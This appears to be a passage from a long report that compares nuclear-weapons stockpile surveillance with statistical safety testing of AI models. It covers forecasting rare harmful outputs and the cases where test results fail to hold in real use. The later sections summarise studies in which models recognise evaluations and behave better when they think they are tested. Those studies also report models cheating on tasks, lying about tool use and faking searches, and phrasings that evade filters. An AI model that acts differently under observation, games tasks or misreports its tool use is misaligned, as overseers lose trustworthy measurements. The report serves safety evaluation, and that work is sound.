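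Classifier scores could also be used to measure margins. If harmful requests average 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.1, on the filter that blocks risk scores above 0.5, then k is 4, and a gradual decline in the average would be a useful warning. But if users discover a phrasing that scores 0.1, the filter will allow those requests, and the average will fall only to 0.892 when 1 percent of harmful requests use it. A sample of 15 harmful requests has an 86 percent chance of containing none with the new phrasing. Like the broken connection in the batteries, the new phrasing can cause failures without a gradual decline in the margin beforehand.

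An operator can also measure the gap between the model's score for an unwanted token and the score for its highest-scoring token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested what is in effect a k-factor for this gap. They took the gap's mean and standard deviation over random inputs, assumed a normal curve, and estimated how often the unwanted token would score highest. To find the true rates, they ran three very small models on about four billion inputs for each kind of text. The rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The normal-curve estimates were barely better than guessing the same number every time, even after Wu and Hilton adjusted the formula to fit known answers.

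A more elaborate extrapolation method did better. It splits the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) into two uncorrelated parts and combines parts from different inputs, so 65,536 runs yield about four billion artificial cases. Methods that searched for inputs triggering the token did even better. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because a search fails completely if the triggering input is too hard to find.

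Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They found that the search methods often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overestimate. Their own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million chance is the product of six successive one-in-ten chances. The method has to assume how activations are distributed, and in tuning, assuming a normal distribution gave about five times the error of assuming one with heavier tails.

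Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate than recombination when over- and underestimates counted about equally. Recombination did better when underestimates were penalized heavily, because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence, not certification, and nobody has yet tested their method on large models. On this evidence, an ordinary k-factor is a poor guide to rare AI outputs.

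### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ignore the middle of the distribution and extrapolate from its worst cases. They call the chance that a query produces an unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods, suggests that in many kinds of data the highest scores follow a straight line:

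log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test. To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the worst has an elicitation probability of 1 percent and the tenth worst has 0.1 percent. A line through these two points implies that the logarithm of the worst query's probability shrinks in magnitude by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query's forecast probability is then 4.6 percent among 10,000 queries and 13 percent among 100,000.

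The same line gives the share of queries with p above some dangerous level, and the chance that at least one answer in the deployment is harmful. That chance can be high even if p is low for every query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

For the main tests, an AI model wrote up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and compared these with the results for far larger sets. They also generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions and looked for ones that led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose, for instance, a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. As a comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores, which is the assumption behind a k-factor. The table gives the average error in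 powers of ten:

| Forecast | Line through the ten worst | Normal curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a dangerous level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The normal curve underestimated the highest probability 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model seem safer than it is.

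Even the better method is off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average (averaging in powers of ten). Many of the misses were on tiny probabilities, where even a large factor makes little practical difference. The average error fell by about 0.7 powers of ten when the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries.

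Most of these results are also based on the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can reveal the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues used this shortcut because repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by about 17 percentage points on average, and three quarters of them correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50 percent.

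The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source and that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked the second assumption over at most three powers of ten. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, twice the longest range they tested.

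Their most useful suggestion for an operator is to track the highest elicitation probability during deployment and keep updating the forecast. If it climbs towards a dangerous level, the operator can act before the behaviour becomes common. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends the approach to agents and trains them so that their worst results lie closer to the line. The training applies a correction only when it would lower the risk on that task, to avoid making an agent more predictable by making it worse.

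### Cheaper ways to find real failures

Some newer methods avoid extrapolation by making rare failures easier to sample. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activations towards compliance. They sample from this version and correct for the change:

estimated probability = (1/N) × Σ (over N answers) of [p(answer) / q(answer)] × h(answer)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give to an answer, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. These estimates could replace the fixed sentences in Jones and colleagues'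 forecasts.

Angell and colleagues also used this method to measure how much a question's wording matters. They had another model rewrite 309 of the harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst rewrite. A margin measured on one wording is therefore weak evidence about the margin on another.

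They then used 30 percent of the rewrites to predict the worst risk in the remaining 70 percent, with good results. But they split the rewrites at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups. This is easier than predicting the response to a new topic. Their method also needs the model's weights and relies on an AI grader, and they have so far applied it only to single answers from models that don't reason at length first.

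*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. Suppose the model is writing 100 answers in parallel, each with a weight of 1 percent, and at a checkpoint two of them seem likely to become harmful. The method copies those two until there are 50, which share the original 2 percent of the weight, and reduces the other 98 to 50, which share the remaining 98 percent. The model then continues all 100. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out harmful.

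Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average whatever signal guides the copying, though a poor signal makes it less precise. The same is true of the classifier-guided samples at Pinterest. Direct sampling needs about a million attempts to reliably estimate a one-in-100,000 probability of a harmful answer. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also samples whole texts, but its experiments concern readability in a small story-writing model, not harm.

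All these methods still need a test that can detect the failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts how many failures users will encounter by multiplying a measured failure probability by the expected number of queries. It repeats the calculation with three definitions of failure, ranging from harmful answers alone to one that also includes gibberish, because the prediction depends on the definition.

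### When to extrapolate

Extrapolation makes sense when failures are extreme cases of something the operator can already see in milder form. Harmful answers to ordinary dangerous questions seem to fit, since their probabilities range from nearly zero to nearly one without an obvious break. The test queries must also resemble the traffic the forecast covers, and the forecast shouldn't extend much beyond the range where someone has checked the method. An operator can do part of that check on its own data by taking a random 1,000 of last month's 100,000 queries, forecasting the worst result in the full set, and comparing the forecast with the actual worst.

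The measured quantity also has to be the one that is changing. In the fine-tuning experiment with harmful medical advice, a model's answers looked normal when it reasoned before answering, but measurements of its internal state showed steady drift. Monitoring the answers alone would have missed that drift, just as monitoring the current would have missed the change in the failing circuit.

Only direct tests can detect a fault that has no milder form. Anthropic's compiler fault sometimes discarded the most likely token, so the model's probabilities could have looked normal while the software returned the wrong word. Similarly, the ten worst queries from the week before contain no trace of a misrouted request, a bug that appears only after an hour idle, or a newly invented way around a filter.

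A shrinking margin is therefore a good reason to investigate. An operator with access to the probabilities can record them for the same answers that it grades, so getting this warning takes little extra work. Wide margins don't reduce the number of answers it must grade, because that number depends on the rarest sudden fault it wants to find.

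## How well has stockpile surveillance worked, and where has it failed?

Random sampling of US nuclear weapons has found hundreds of problems that led to some action. But government auditors have repeatedly found that the laboratories ran far fewer tests than planned.

### What four decades of tests found

In 1996 GAO, Congress's auditor, counted about 14,000 weapons tested by the programme since 1958. The count starts some years before regular surveillance began in the mid-1960s. *Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to Congress from the same year, describes the 14,000 as "weapons, systems, and components", so not all of them were complete weapons.

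| Result | Number | Per 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of any kind | about 2,400 | 171 |
| Significant findings (a defect or failure) | over 1,200 | over 86 |
| Actionable findings | 370 | 26 |
| Retrofits and major design changes | 118 | 8 |

An actionable finding is one that lowers the weapon's reliability rating or leads to action. The term is broad, since about two thirds of these findings led only to a process change or to no physical change at all.

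None of these ratios gives the fraction of weapons that are defective, because one finding may concern a single weapon and another a design error in every weapon of a type. The closest figure is GAO's: about 1.3 percent of the tests identified failures, meaning flaws that would stop a weapon from operating as intended. But that figure is an average over many weapon types and nearly 40 years, and it includes faults that engineers have since corrected.

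### Which problems did sampling find?

*Stockpile surveillance*, a 1995 review by the weapons laboratories (Johnson, Keller and colleagues), says that problems came to light through the sampling programme, but also through routine stockpile management, underground nuclear tests and research. Every weapon type that the laboratories expected to keep until 2000 had had some problems.

Sampling produced more than 75 percent of the findings in the review and an earlier Sandia study, according to *Managing the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Civiak, 2000). Most of the others came from the armed forces or from workers building or repairing weapons. Civiak, a former White House budget examiner, wrote the report for Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. The report counts about 800 "distinct" findings while GAO counts 2,400, probably because the report counts a recurring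 problem once. The two agree fairly well on actionable findings, with about 400 and 370 respectively.

At Anthropic, by contrast, users noticed the faults in the company's servers and in Claude Code before its own tests identified them. Weapons engineers get no user reports, because nobody uses a stored warhead, so the 75 percent share is weak evidence of how much sampling would find in a product with millions of users.

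It is harder to establish how much nuclear testing contributed. According to Civiak, the earlier Sandia study credited it with no actionable findings, while the 1995 review credited it with revealing or confirming three. Miller, Brown and Alonso, who were managers at Livermore, describe a much larger role in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (1987). They write that a third of the designs that entered the stockpile after 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems, and that in three quarters of those cases a nuclear test had also revealed the problem.

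### Durable weapons or weak tests?

These counts are part of a long dispute about what a low number of defects means. One side concludes that the weapons are durable, while the other thinks that some faults show up only in a nuclear explosion.

*No Serious Problems* (Mello, 1995), also written for Tri-Valley CAREs, argues that the weapons are durable. Of some 300 problems in the Sandia study, half had no effect on reliability, and fewer than a tenth would have reduced the chance of a full-strength explosion by 10 percent or more. No weapon had ever left the stockpile mainly because of its age. Civiak adds that more than three quarters of actionable findings came within eight years of a weapon entering the stockpile. After that, each weapon type had fewer than one actionable finding every ten years.

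Civiak also cites a model by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The model predicts that fewer than 2 percent of warheads would fail in their first 30 years even if nobody looked for or repaired defects. Engineers had examined 59 weapons more than 27 years old and found no defects.

The number of findings per test did fall after eight years. At 11 tests a year, less than one finding in ten years means less than one per 110 tests, whereas the whole programme averaged about one per 35. But part of the fall would occur even if the weapons never changed, because testers find the common faults first and don't count a fault as new once they have recorded it.

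Finding no defects in the 59 old weapons shows, with 90 percent confidence, only that the defect fraction is below about 4 percent, which is three times the programme's overall failure rate. Sampling could also have missed rare faults in younger weapons. If 1 percent of a type is defective, testing 11 weapons a year for ten years has only a 67 percent chance of including a defective one.

Miller and colleagues object mainly to the kind of test. They say that in every case that later needed a nuclear test, the laboratories had thought the weapon reliable and adequately tested when it entered service. The W68 and W84 warheads produced smaller explosions than experienced designers had predicted from the production specifications, and the designers could not explain why even afterwards. Taking either warhead apart and inspecting it would probably not have revealed the shortfall, since nobody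 knew what to look for.

Ray Kidder, a physicist at the same laboratory, wrote a competing report for Congress in 1987. According to Mello's summary, Kidder replied that nine of the 14 weapon types that had needed nuclear tests dated from the 1960s, when the laboratories had hurried designs into service during a pause in testing. The other five cases, from the 1980s, also came from gaps in testing. In two of them, the factory version differed from the prototype and had never been tested. Kidder concluded that these faults came from untested designs and provided little evidence about well-tested weapons in storage.

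Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Miller and colleagues worked for a laboratory that wanted to continue nuclear testing, while Mello and Civiak wrote for opponents of its budget. Later evidence supports the view that the warheads age well. JASON reported in 2009 that it had found no sign that ageing and refurbishment had made deployed warheads riskier to certify. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* quotes a similar finding from JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the degradation so far does not call present performance into question. Miller and colleagues have the better argument on design faults in the nuclear package, because Kidder's own cases show that laboratories can wrongly believe they have tested a weapon enough.

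An AI operator with a low failure count has the same difficulty, because the model may be good or the grader may be overlooking its faults. In Anthropic's 2025 evaluations, a grader overlooked faults.

### Tests that did not take place

The detection formulas apply only to completed tests, and for years engineers completed fewer than the plan required. The table shows some of the worst cases from three audits. The last two columns give the chance of testing at least one faulty weapon if a tenth of the weapons had a fault that such tests could reveal.

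| Weapon and type of test | Period | Planned | Done | Chance as planned | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W88, flight | 1992–1995 | 12 | 3 | 72% | 27% |
| W88, laboratory | 1992–1995 | 28 | 15 | 95% | 79% |
| W62, flight | 1997–2000 | 8 | 5 | 57% | 41% |
| W80-1, flight | 1997–2000 | 16 | 11 | 81% | 69% |
| W62, laboratory | to September 2005 | 36 | 13 | 98% | 75% |

The delays came mainly from gaps in safety approvals and planning, not from the weapons themselves. GAO found that W88 flight tests had stopped for more than a year because the Pantex Plant lacked an approved safety study for taking the warhead apart. When the Rocky Flats plant stopped production in 1989, nobody had planned where else to test pits, the plutonium cores of the weapons, and the resulting backlog reached four to five years. Officials later dropped about ten of the overdue pit tests, saying they already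 had enough data.

GAO recommended written plans for catching up and for the closure of a test site. Five years later, the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that five of the nine weapon types still had significant backlogs. One cause was the 1995 transfer of valve testing from a plant in Ohio to Los Alamos. The department transferred no money with the work, and the tests took nearly four years to restart.

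Sandia regarded a shortfall of 25 percent over four years as a "significant concern". The size of the shortfall depended on how one counted ten flight tests that had produced no useful information. The department called these "no tests", left them out of the backlog and did not intend to repeat most of them. The auditors counted them as missing, which is correct, because a flight that yields no data can't reveal a defect.

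The department promised to clear most of the backlog by early fiscal year 2003. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit on Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2006) found that in September 2005 laboratory tests were behind schedule for seven of the nine types, and flight tests for six. The backlog had grown for most systems and components since 2000. A newly identified hazard had halted work at Pantex, a contractor had submitted poor safety analyses, and a security scare over removable computer media had interrupted surveillance at one site for six or seven months.

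Investigations were also slow, which made catching defects early less useful. According to the same audit, officials were supposed to decide within 45 working days whether an anomaly needed an investigation, but in some cases they took more than 300. Most of the investigations auditors examined had been open for more than a year.

Officials consistently said that the stockpile met military requirements. They were not worried about the W88, for example, because they had tested many new W88s that had never entered the stockpile. Such tests can reveal a design fault but not the effects of storage. Officials also told GAO that testing of most key components could stop for about three years before the loss of confidence became a concern. The audits don't identify a serious defect that went unnoticed because of a missed test, so the evidence shows that missed tests made defects less likely to be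 detected, but not that they caused harm.

The AI counterpart is a planned evaluation that nobody runs or that returns no usable result. There is evidence of a worse problem in medicine, where most of the AI tools in a review cited by Dolin and colleagues had no surveillance plan. Without an agreed schedule for language models, outsiders can't tell when a company misses a test.

### When the test equipment ages

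Sandia's laboratory at Pantex spins weapon components in large centrifuges to imitate launch and re-entry. In October 2013, Sandia shut down the centrifuge for Navy weapons because of excessive noise and vibration. Its drive unit caught fire the following May, and tests on the machine did not resume until September 2015. Sandia traced the vibration to deteriorating metal in the centrifuge's arm.

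DOE Office of Inspector General's *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Weapons Evaluation Test Laboratory* (2017) gives the results for fiscal years 2013 to 2015. Sandia completed 88 of the 107 planned laboratory tests, and four of the eight weapon types fell short:

| Weapon type | Planned | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| B61 | 15 | 12 |
| W78 | 13 | 9 |
| W80 | 14 | 8 |
| W88 | 13 | 7 |
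| W87 | 5 | 13 |
| The other three types | 47 | 49 |

Sandia carried out 98 tests, equal to 92 percent of the number planned, but ten of these were extra tests on types that had already met their targets. For instance, Sandia switched from the W78 to the W87 because a new safety rule limited who could handle explosives and the W78 contained a large amount. The eight extra W87 tests cannot reveal a fault found only in the W78. An overall completion rate can therefore hide a gap in one stratum, just as a large sample of English conversations can hide a lack of Icelandic ones.

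An AI operator's test equipment consists of the grader, the logging software and whatever sends the test requests. Such equipment has failed at least once, when the single-token test stopped working for GPT-4.1 on OpenRouter.

### Missing records

Engineers can only decide whether an odd-looking part is defective if they know what it was supposed to look like. Miller and colleagues doubted that the records were good enough. They argued that "a perfect specification has never yet been written" because factory workers learn to fill the gaps and often don't write down how. Mello answered that nuclear tests had nearly always gone as designers predicted, which would be unlikely if small undocumented differences mattered much.

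A later case supports Miller and colleagues' point that old work is hard to reproduce. The W76 warhead contains a material code-named Fogbank, which factories made in the 1980s. When the programme needed more, recertifying the production process took substantial effort and was not finished until 2008, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). The Council considers the new production satisfactory, so the gap in production caused delay and expense but apparently no lasting damage.

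AI systems can have the same problem if nobody records why a piece of software is there. Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they thought was obsolete and exposed a compiler fault it had been hiding.

The programme also kept poor records of its decisions. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy (DOE) that runs the weapons programme, sets a yearly number of tests for each weapon type. Contractors who wanted to change that number had to fill in a form with their reasons. *The National Nuclear Security Administration's Universal Change Control Process* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2023) found that no rule required anyone to keep the completed forms. Federal managers could change the plan without filling in a form. NNSA had intended to store the forms in a central database but never built it.

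As a result, NNSA could not easily look for patterns, such as a machine that kept causing cancellations, and explanations were lost when employees left. The auditors had planned to check whether the process recorded harm to the testing programme, but the data were so unreliable that they investigated the causes of the unreliability instead. NNSA corrected the rules and began work on the database during the audit.

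An AI operator could make the same mistake by replacing its grader or dropping a set of test questions without recording the change. A later fall in the failure rate might reflect an easier test. None of Anthropic's published incidents was of this kind, so the only evidence for this concern comes from weapons surveillance.

### A programme "becoming inadequate"

JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) concludes that the lifetimes of the warheads could be extended for decades. It also warns that the surveillance programme "is becoming inadequate" and that stewardship of the stockpile can't go on succeeding unless NNSA revises the programme. These conclusions are compatible because a stockpile can be sound while the means of detecting future problems deteriorate. The conclusion about warhead lifetimes also depends partly on earlier surveillance.

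JASON's public summary gives no figures for the decline, but the budget is consistent with it. Surveillance funding fell from $195 million in fiscal year 2007 to $158 million in 2009, according to the National Research Council. It then rose to $239 million in the 2011 budget. A follow-up audit in 2012 found that NNSA had expanded laboratory tests, but also that it had judged one part of the programme by the percentage of its budget spent. By that measure, a year of expensive tests would have counted as a full success even if they found nothing because they were done in the wrong place. NNSA replaced the measure after the auditors objected.

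The corresponding danger for AI is that the tests stay the same while users and their methods change. *JailbreaksOverTime* provides good evidence of this, since its unchanged detector missed a growing share of jailbreaks.

### Smaller stocks, dearer tests

The US stockpile shrank by 75 percent between 1989 and September 2009, to 5,113 warheads, but the number of tests needed to find a defect hardly falls as a stockpile shrinks. If a weapon type goes from 2,000 units to 500, meeting the programme's two-year detection goal still takes about 22 tests, equal to 4.4 percent of the stock instead of 1.1 percent. Each year engineers also take one weapon of each type and destroy some of its components in tests. Over 30 years, that uses parts from 6 percent of the smaller stock, or 1.5 percent of the larger.

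Test hardware can run out as well. GAO reported in 1996 that the department had almost used up the instrument packages for W62 flight tests, because the warhead had stayed in service longer than planned. The company that made the packages had gone out of business.

NNSA responded by taking apart fewer units of each type and collecting more useful data from each, especially on trends with age. The National Research Council supported the idea but found that it lacked funding and detailed plans. Taking apart fewer units also makes it less likely that a rare dud will be sampled.

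This weakness has no close AI counterpart, because testing does not use up a model. The closest equivalent is a model version that is in service for only a few days, which leaves little time to collect and grade a sample before the next version replaces it. This time limit follows from simple arithmetic, but no comparable audit has measured how much it matters in practice.

### How reporting hid the uncertainty

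The programme has long reported its reliability figures without confidence levels, and the figures include an assumed reliability of 1.0 for the nuclear explosive package. Both practices made all these gaps harder to see.

A confidence level would have reflected the shortfall in the W62's laboratory tests. If no test found a defect, engineers could have said with 90 percent confidence that the defect fraction was no more than about 6 percent after the 36 planned tests, but no more than 16 percent after the 13 that took place. A reliability figure that changes only when a test finds a defect would have been the same in both cases. A programme that uses such a figure can protect a good rating by testing less, even if nobody intends it.

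The figure of 1.0 has a similar effect. Engineers multiply the reliability of the nuclear package by the reliability of the weapon's other parts, because both must work. If the other parts are 97 percent reliable, rating the package at 1.0 gives the whole weapon a reliability of 97 percent. If the package were 98 percent reliable, the correct figure would be about 95 percent. Nobody has shown that the package is that unreliable, and it may well be close to perfect. But a reader who sees 1.0 can't tell whether it was measured or assumed, and the problems that Miller and colleagues describe are a reason to check.

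Reporting an AI model's failure rate without the number of tests behind it is a mistake similar to leaving out the confidence level. A safety score can also repeat the mistake behind the 1.0 if it treats untested languages or unlogged conversations as free of faults. Both mistakes are easy to make, but the weapons audits don't show how often AI companies make them.

Secrecy can hide uncertainty more directly. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (July 2026) reported that NNSA had blacked out an entire unclassified summary on plutonium ageing. NNSA often cites ageing plutonium as a reason for its expensive plan to make new pits, so outsiders need such findings to judge whether the plan is necessary. AI providers can also withhold information, as several did when Chauvin and colleagues asked them about suspected model changes.

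## Do test results hold for real use?

A sample can reveal a defect only if the test does. Weapons and AI models have both passed tests and then failed in use.

### Weapons that passed their tests

Soon after the United States entered the Second World War, its submarine captains reported that Mark 14 torpedoes were passing under targets or hitting them without exploding. The torpedoes ran about ten feet deeper than their setting. The navy had checked the depth with practice warheads, which were lighter than real ones, so the practice torpedoes ran higher. Firing more of them would have given a more precise measurement of the practice torpedo's depth, but not the real torpedo's. Separately, the contact exploder's firing pin tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely, but often worked after a glancing blow.

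Realistic firing tests eventually exposed the faults, but later tests also missed problems. Young and Moulton quote a panel on the nuclear stockpile, which observed in the early 2000s that new conventional munitions had often been less reliable in combat than extensive testing had suggested.

Nuclear weapons can't be tested under fully realistic conditions. Flight tests leave out the nuclear material, so they can't show that the real nuclear package would explode after the cold and vibration of flight. Young and Moulton still think flight tests remove doubts that laboratory tests cannot, and suggest spending more of a limited budget on them.

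Testing can also damage units, as the military's routine checks of stored electronics did. Even a much gentler yearly check that damages one sound unit in 50 will have damaged about a third of the units after 20 years.

One answer was the "wooden round", a munition that needs almost no maintenance. The maker stresses every part before assembly to weed out weak ones, then seals the weapon in an inert atmosphere, with no connections for outside test equipment. The military still normally tests a random sample to confirm the shelf life, but it leaves the others alone.

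Tests don't damage a language model, but an agent under test can itself do damage if it has access to real files or services.

### Models that recognise a test

The analogy with weapons is weakest here because an AI model can often distinguish a test from real use, whereas a torpedo can't distinguish a practice shot from an attack.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model was scored by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

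These scores depend partly on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. The models also tended to judge Claude's conversations to be more like real use than other models' conversations. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, which doesn't show that they think about it unprompted or act on it.

OpenAI's own tests were even easier to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched the original model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for safety or about how it was being overseen or scored. The replays in the second row are real conversations for which the model wrote a new last answer.

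| Source of transcript | Identified as a test | Reasoning mentions a safety test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replays | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

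The model identified tests largely by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor substitute for asking it whether it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent. Counting only these mentions would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

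*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open-weight models. The models' internal activations distinguished test questions from ordinary chat, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in each model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would mention a test.

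Part of that signal may come from the prompt's style. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that superficial cues, such as a multiple-choice layout, can lead models both to detect tests and to change their behaviour. It recommends giving a model pairs of prompts that mean the same thing, one worded like a test and the other like real use.

### How recognition changes the results

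Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post by peralice (2026), describes a task built to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

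*Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, added a similar note to its prompts. Bias fell in almost all the models given the note. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations instead of its prompt. When Anthropic suppressed activations associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

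Test results can also be too pessimistic. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar real situations. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was false.

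These findings may be compatible. In the other two experiments, the notes that improved behaviour identified the test as one of behaviour, so the models could guess what the testers wanted. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. A model's behaviour seems to depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested.

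Companies now report test awareness more fully than its effect on model behavior. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of test awareness and doesn't always put that awareness into words. In the system card for Mythos 5.2 (the safety report that accompanies the model), Anthropic reports that 43 percent of audit transcripts showed internal signs that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is sound, because a reader can't correct a failure rate without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

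A larger sample does not help. Let w be the share of tests that a model recognises:

measured failure rate = w × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose the bank's assistant fails in 1 percent of real conversations and 1 percent of tests it doesn't recognise as tests, but in only 0.2 percent of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 90 percent of tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.28 percent. With a million tests, the margin of error is only about 0.01 percentage points, but the measured rate is still less than a third of the true rate.

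In the worst case, a fault never appears in a test that the model recognises. If the model recognises 98.9 percent of tests, the lowest figure in OpenAI's experiment, only the other 1.1 percent can reveal the fault. Finding a fault that occurs in one real conversation in 10,000 would then take about 2.1 million tests instead of 23,000. No experiment has shown a fault this well hidden. A model that can identify a test when asked also may not do so unprompted.

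### Written tests, real conversations and replays

An operator can avoid the problem by studying real conversations, but only after release, when any failures have already reached users. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a compromise. They took conversations with a model already in service, removed the model's last answer from each, and had a newer model write a replacement.

| Source | Main gain | Main loss |
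|---|---|---|
| Written test prompts | Can cover rare and dangerous situations before anyone meets them | Models often recognise them, and they don't show how common a failure is |
| Sampled real conversations | Show how often failures occur in use | Users meet the failures first, and private conversations may be missing |
| Replayed conversations | Estimate failure rates before release from realistic requests | Reflect last month's users, who can't react to the new answers |

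Williams and colleagues tested replays on four releases of GPT-5 models, with about 1.3 million conversations. An AI grader labelled each new answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the results with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures. Here are some of them, per 100,000 answers:

| Misbehaviour | Earlier model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
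|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

Across three releases, replays correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven. But replays forecast the actual rates for GPT-5.4 no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They did better than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories with large changes, which an operator most needs to know about.

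The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live service. Williams and colleagues separated the causes and found that changes in what users asked accounted for errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The tests with practice torpedoes had the same kind of problem, since the procedure was realistic but the torpedoes' weight was not.

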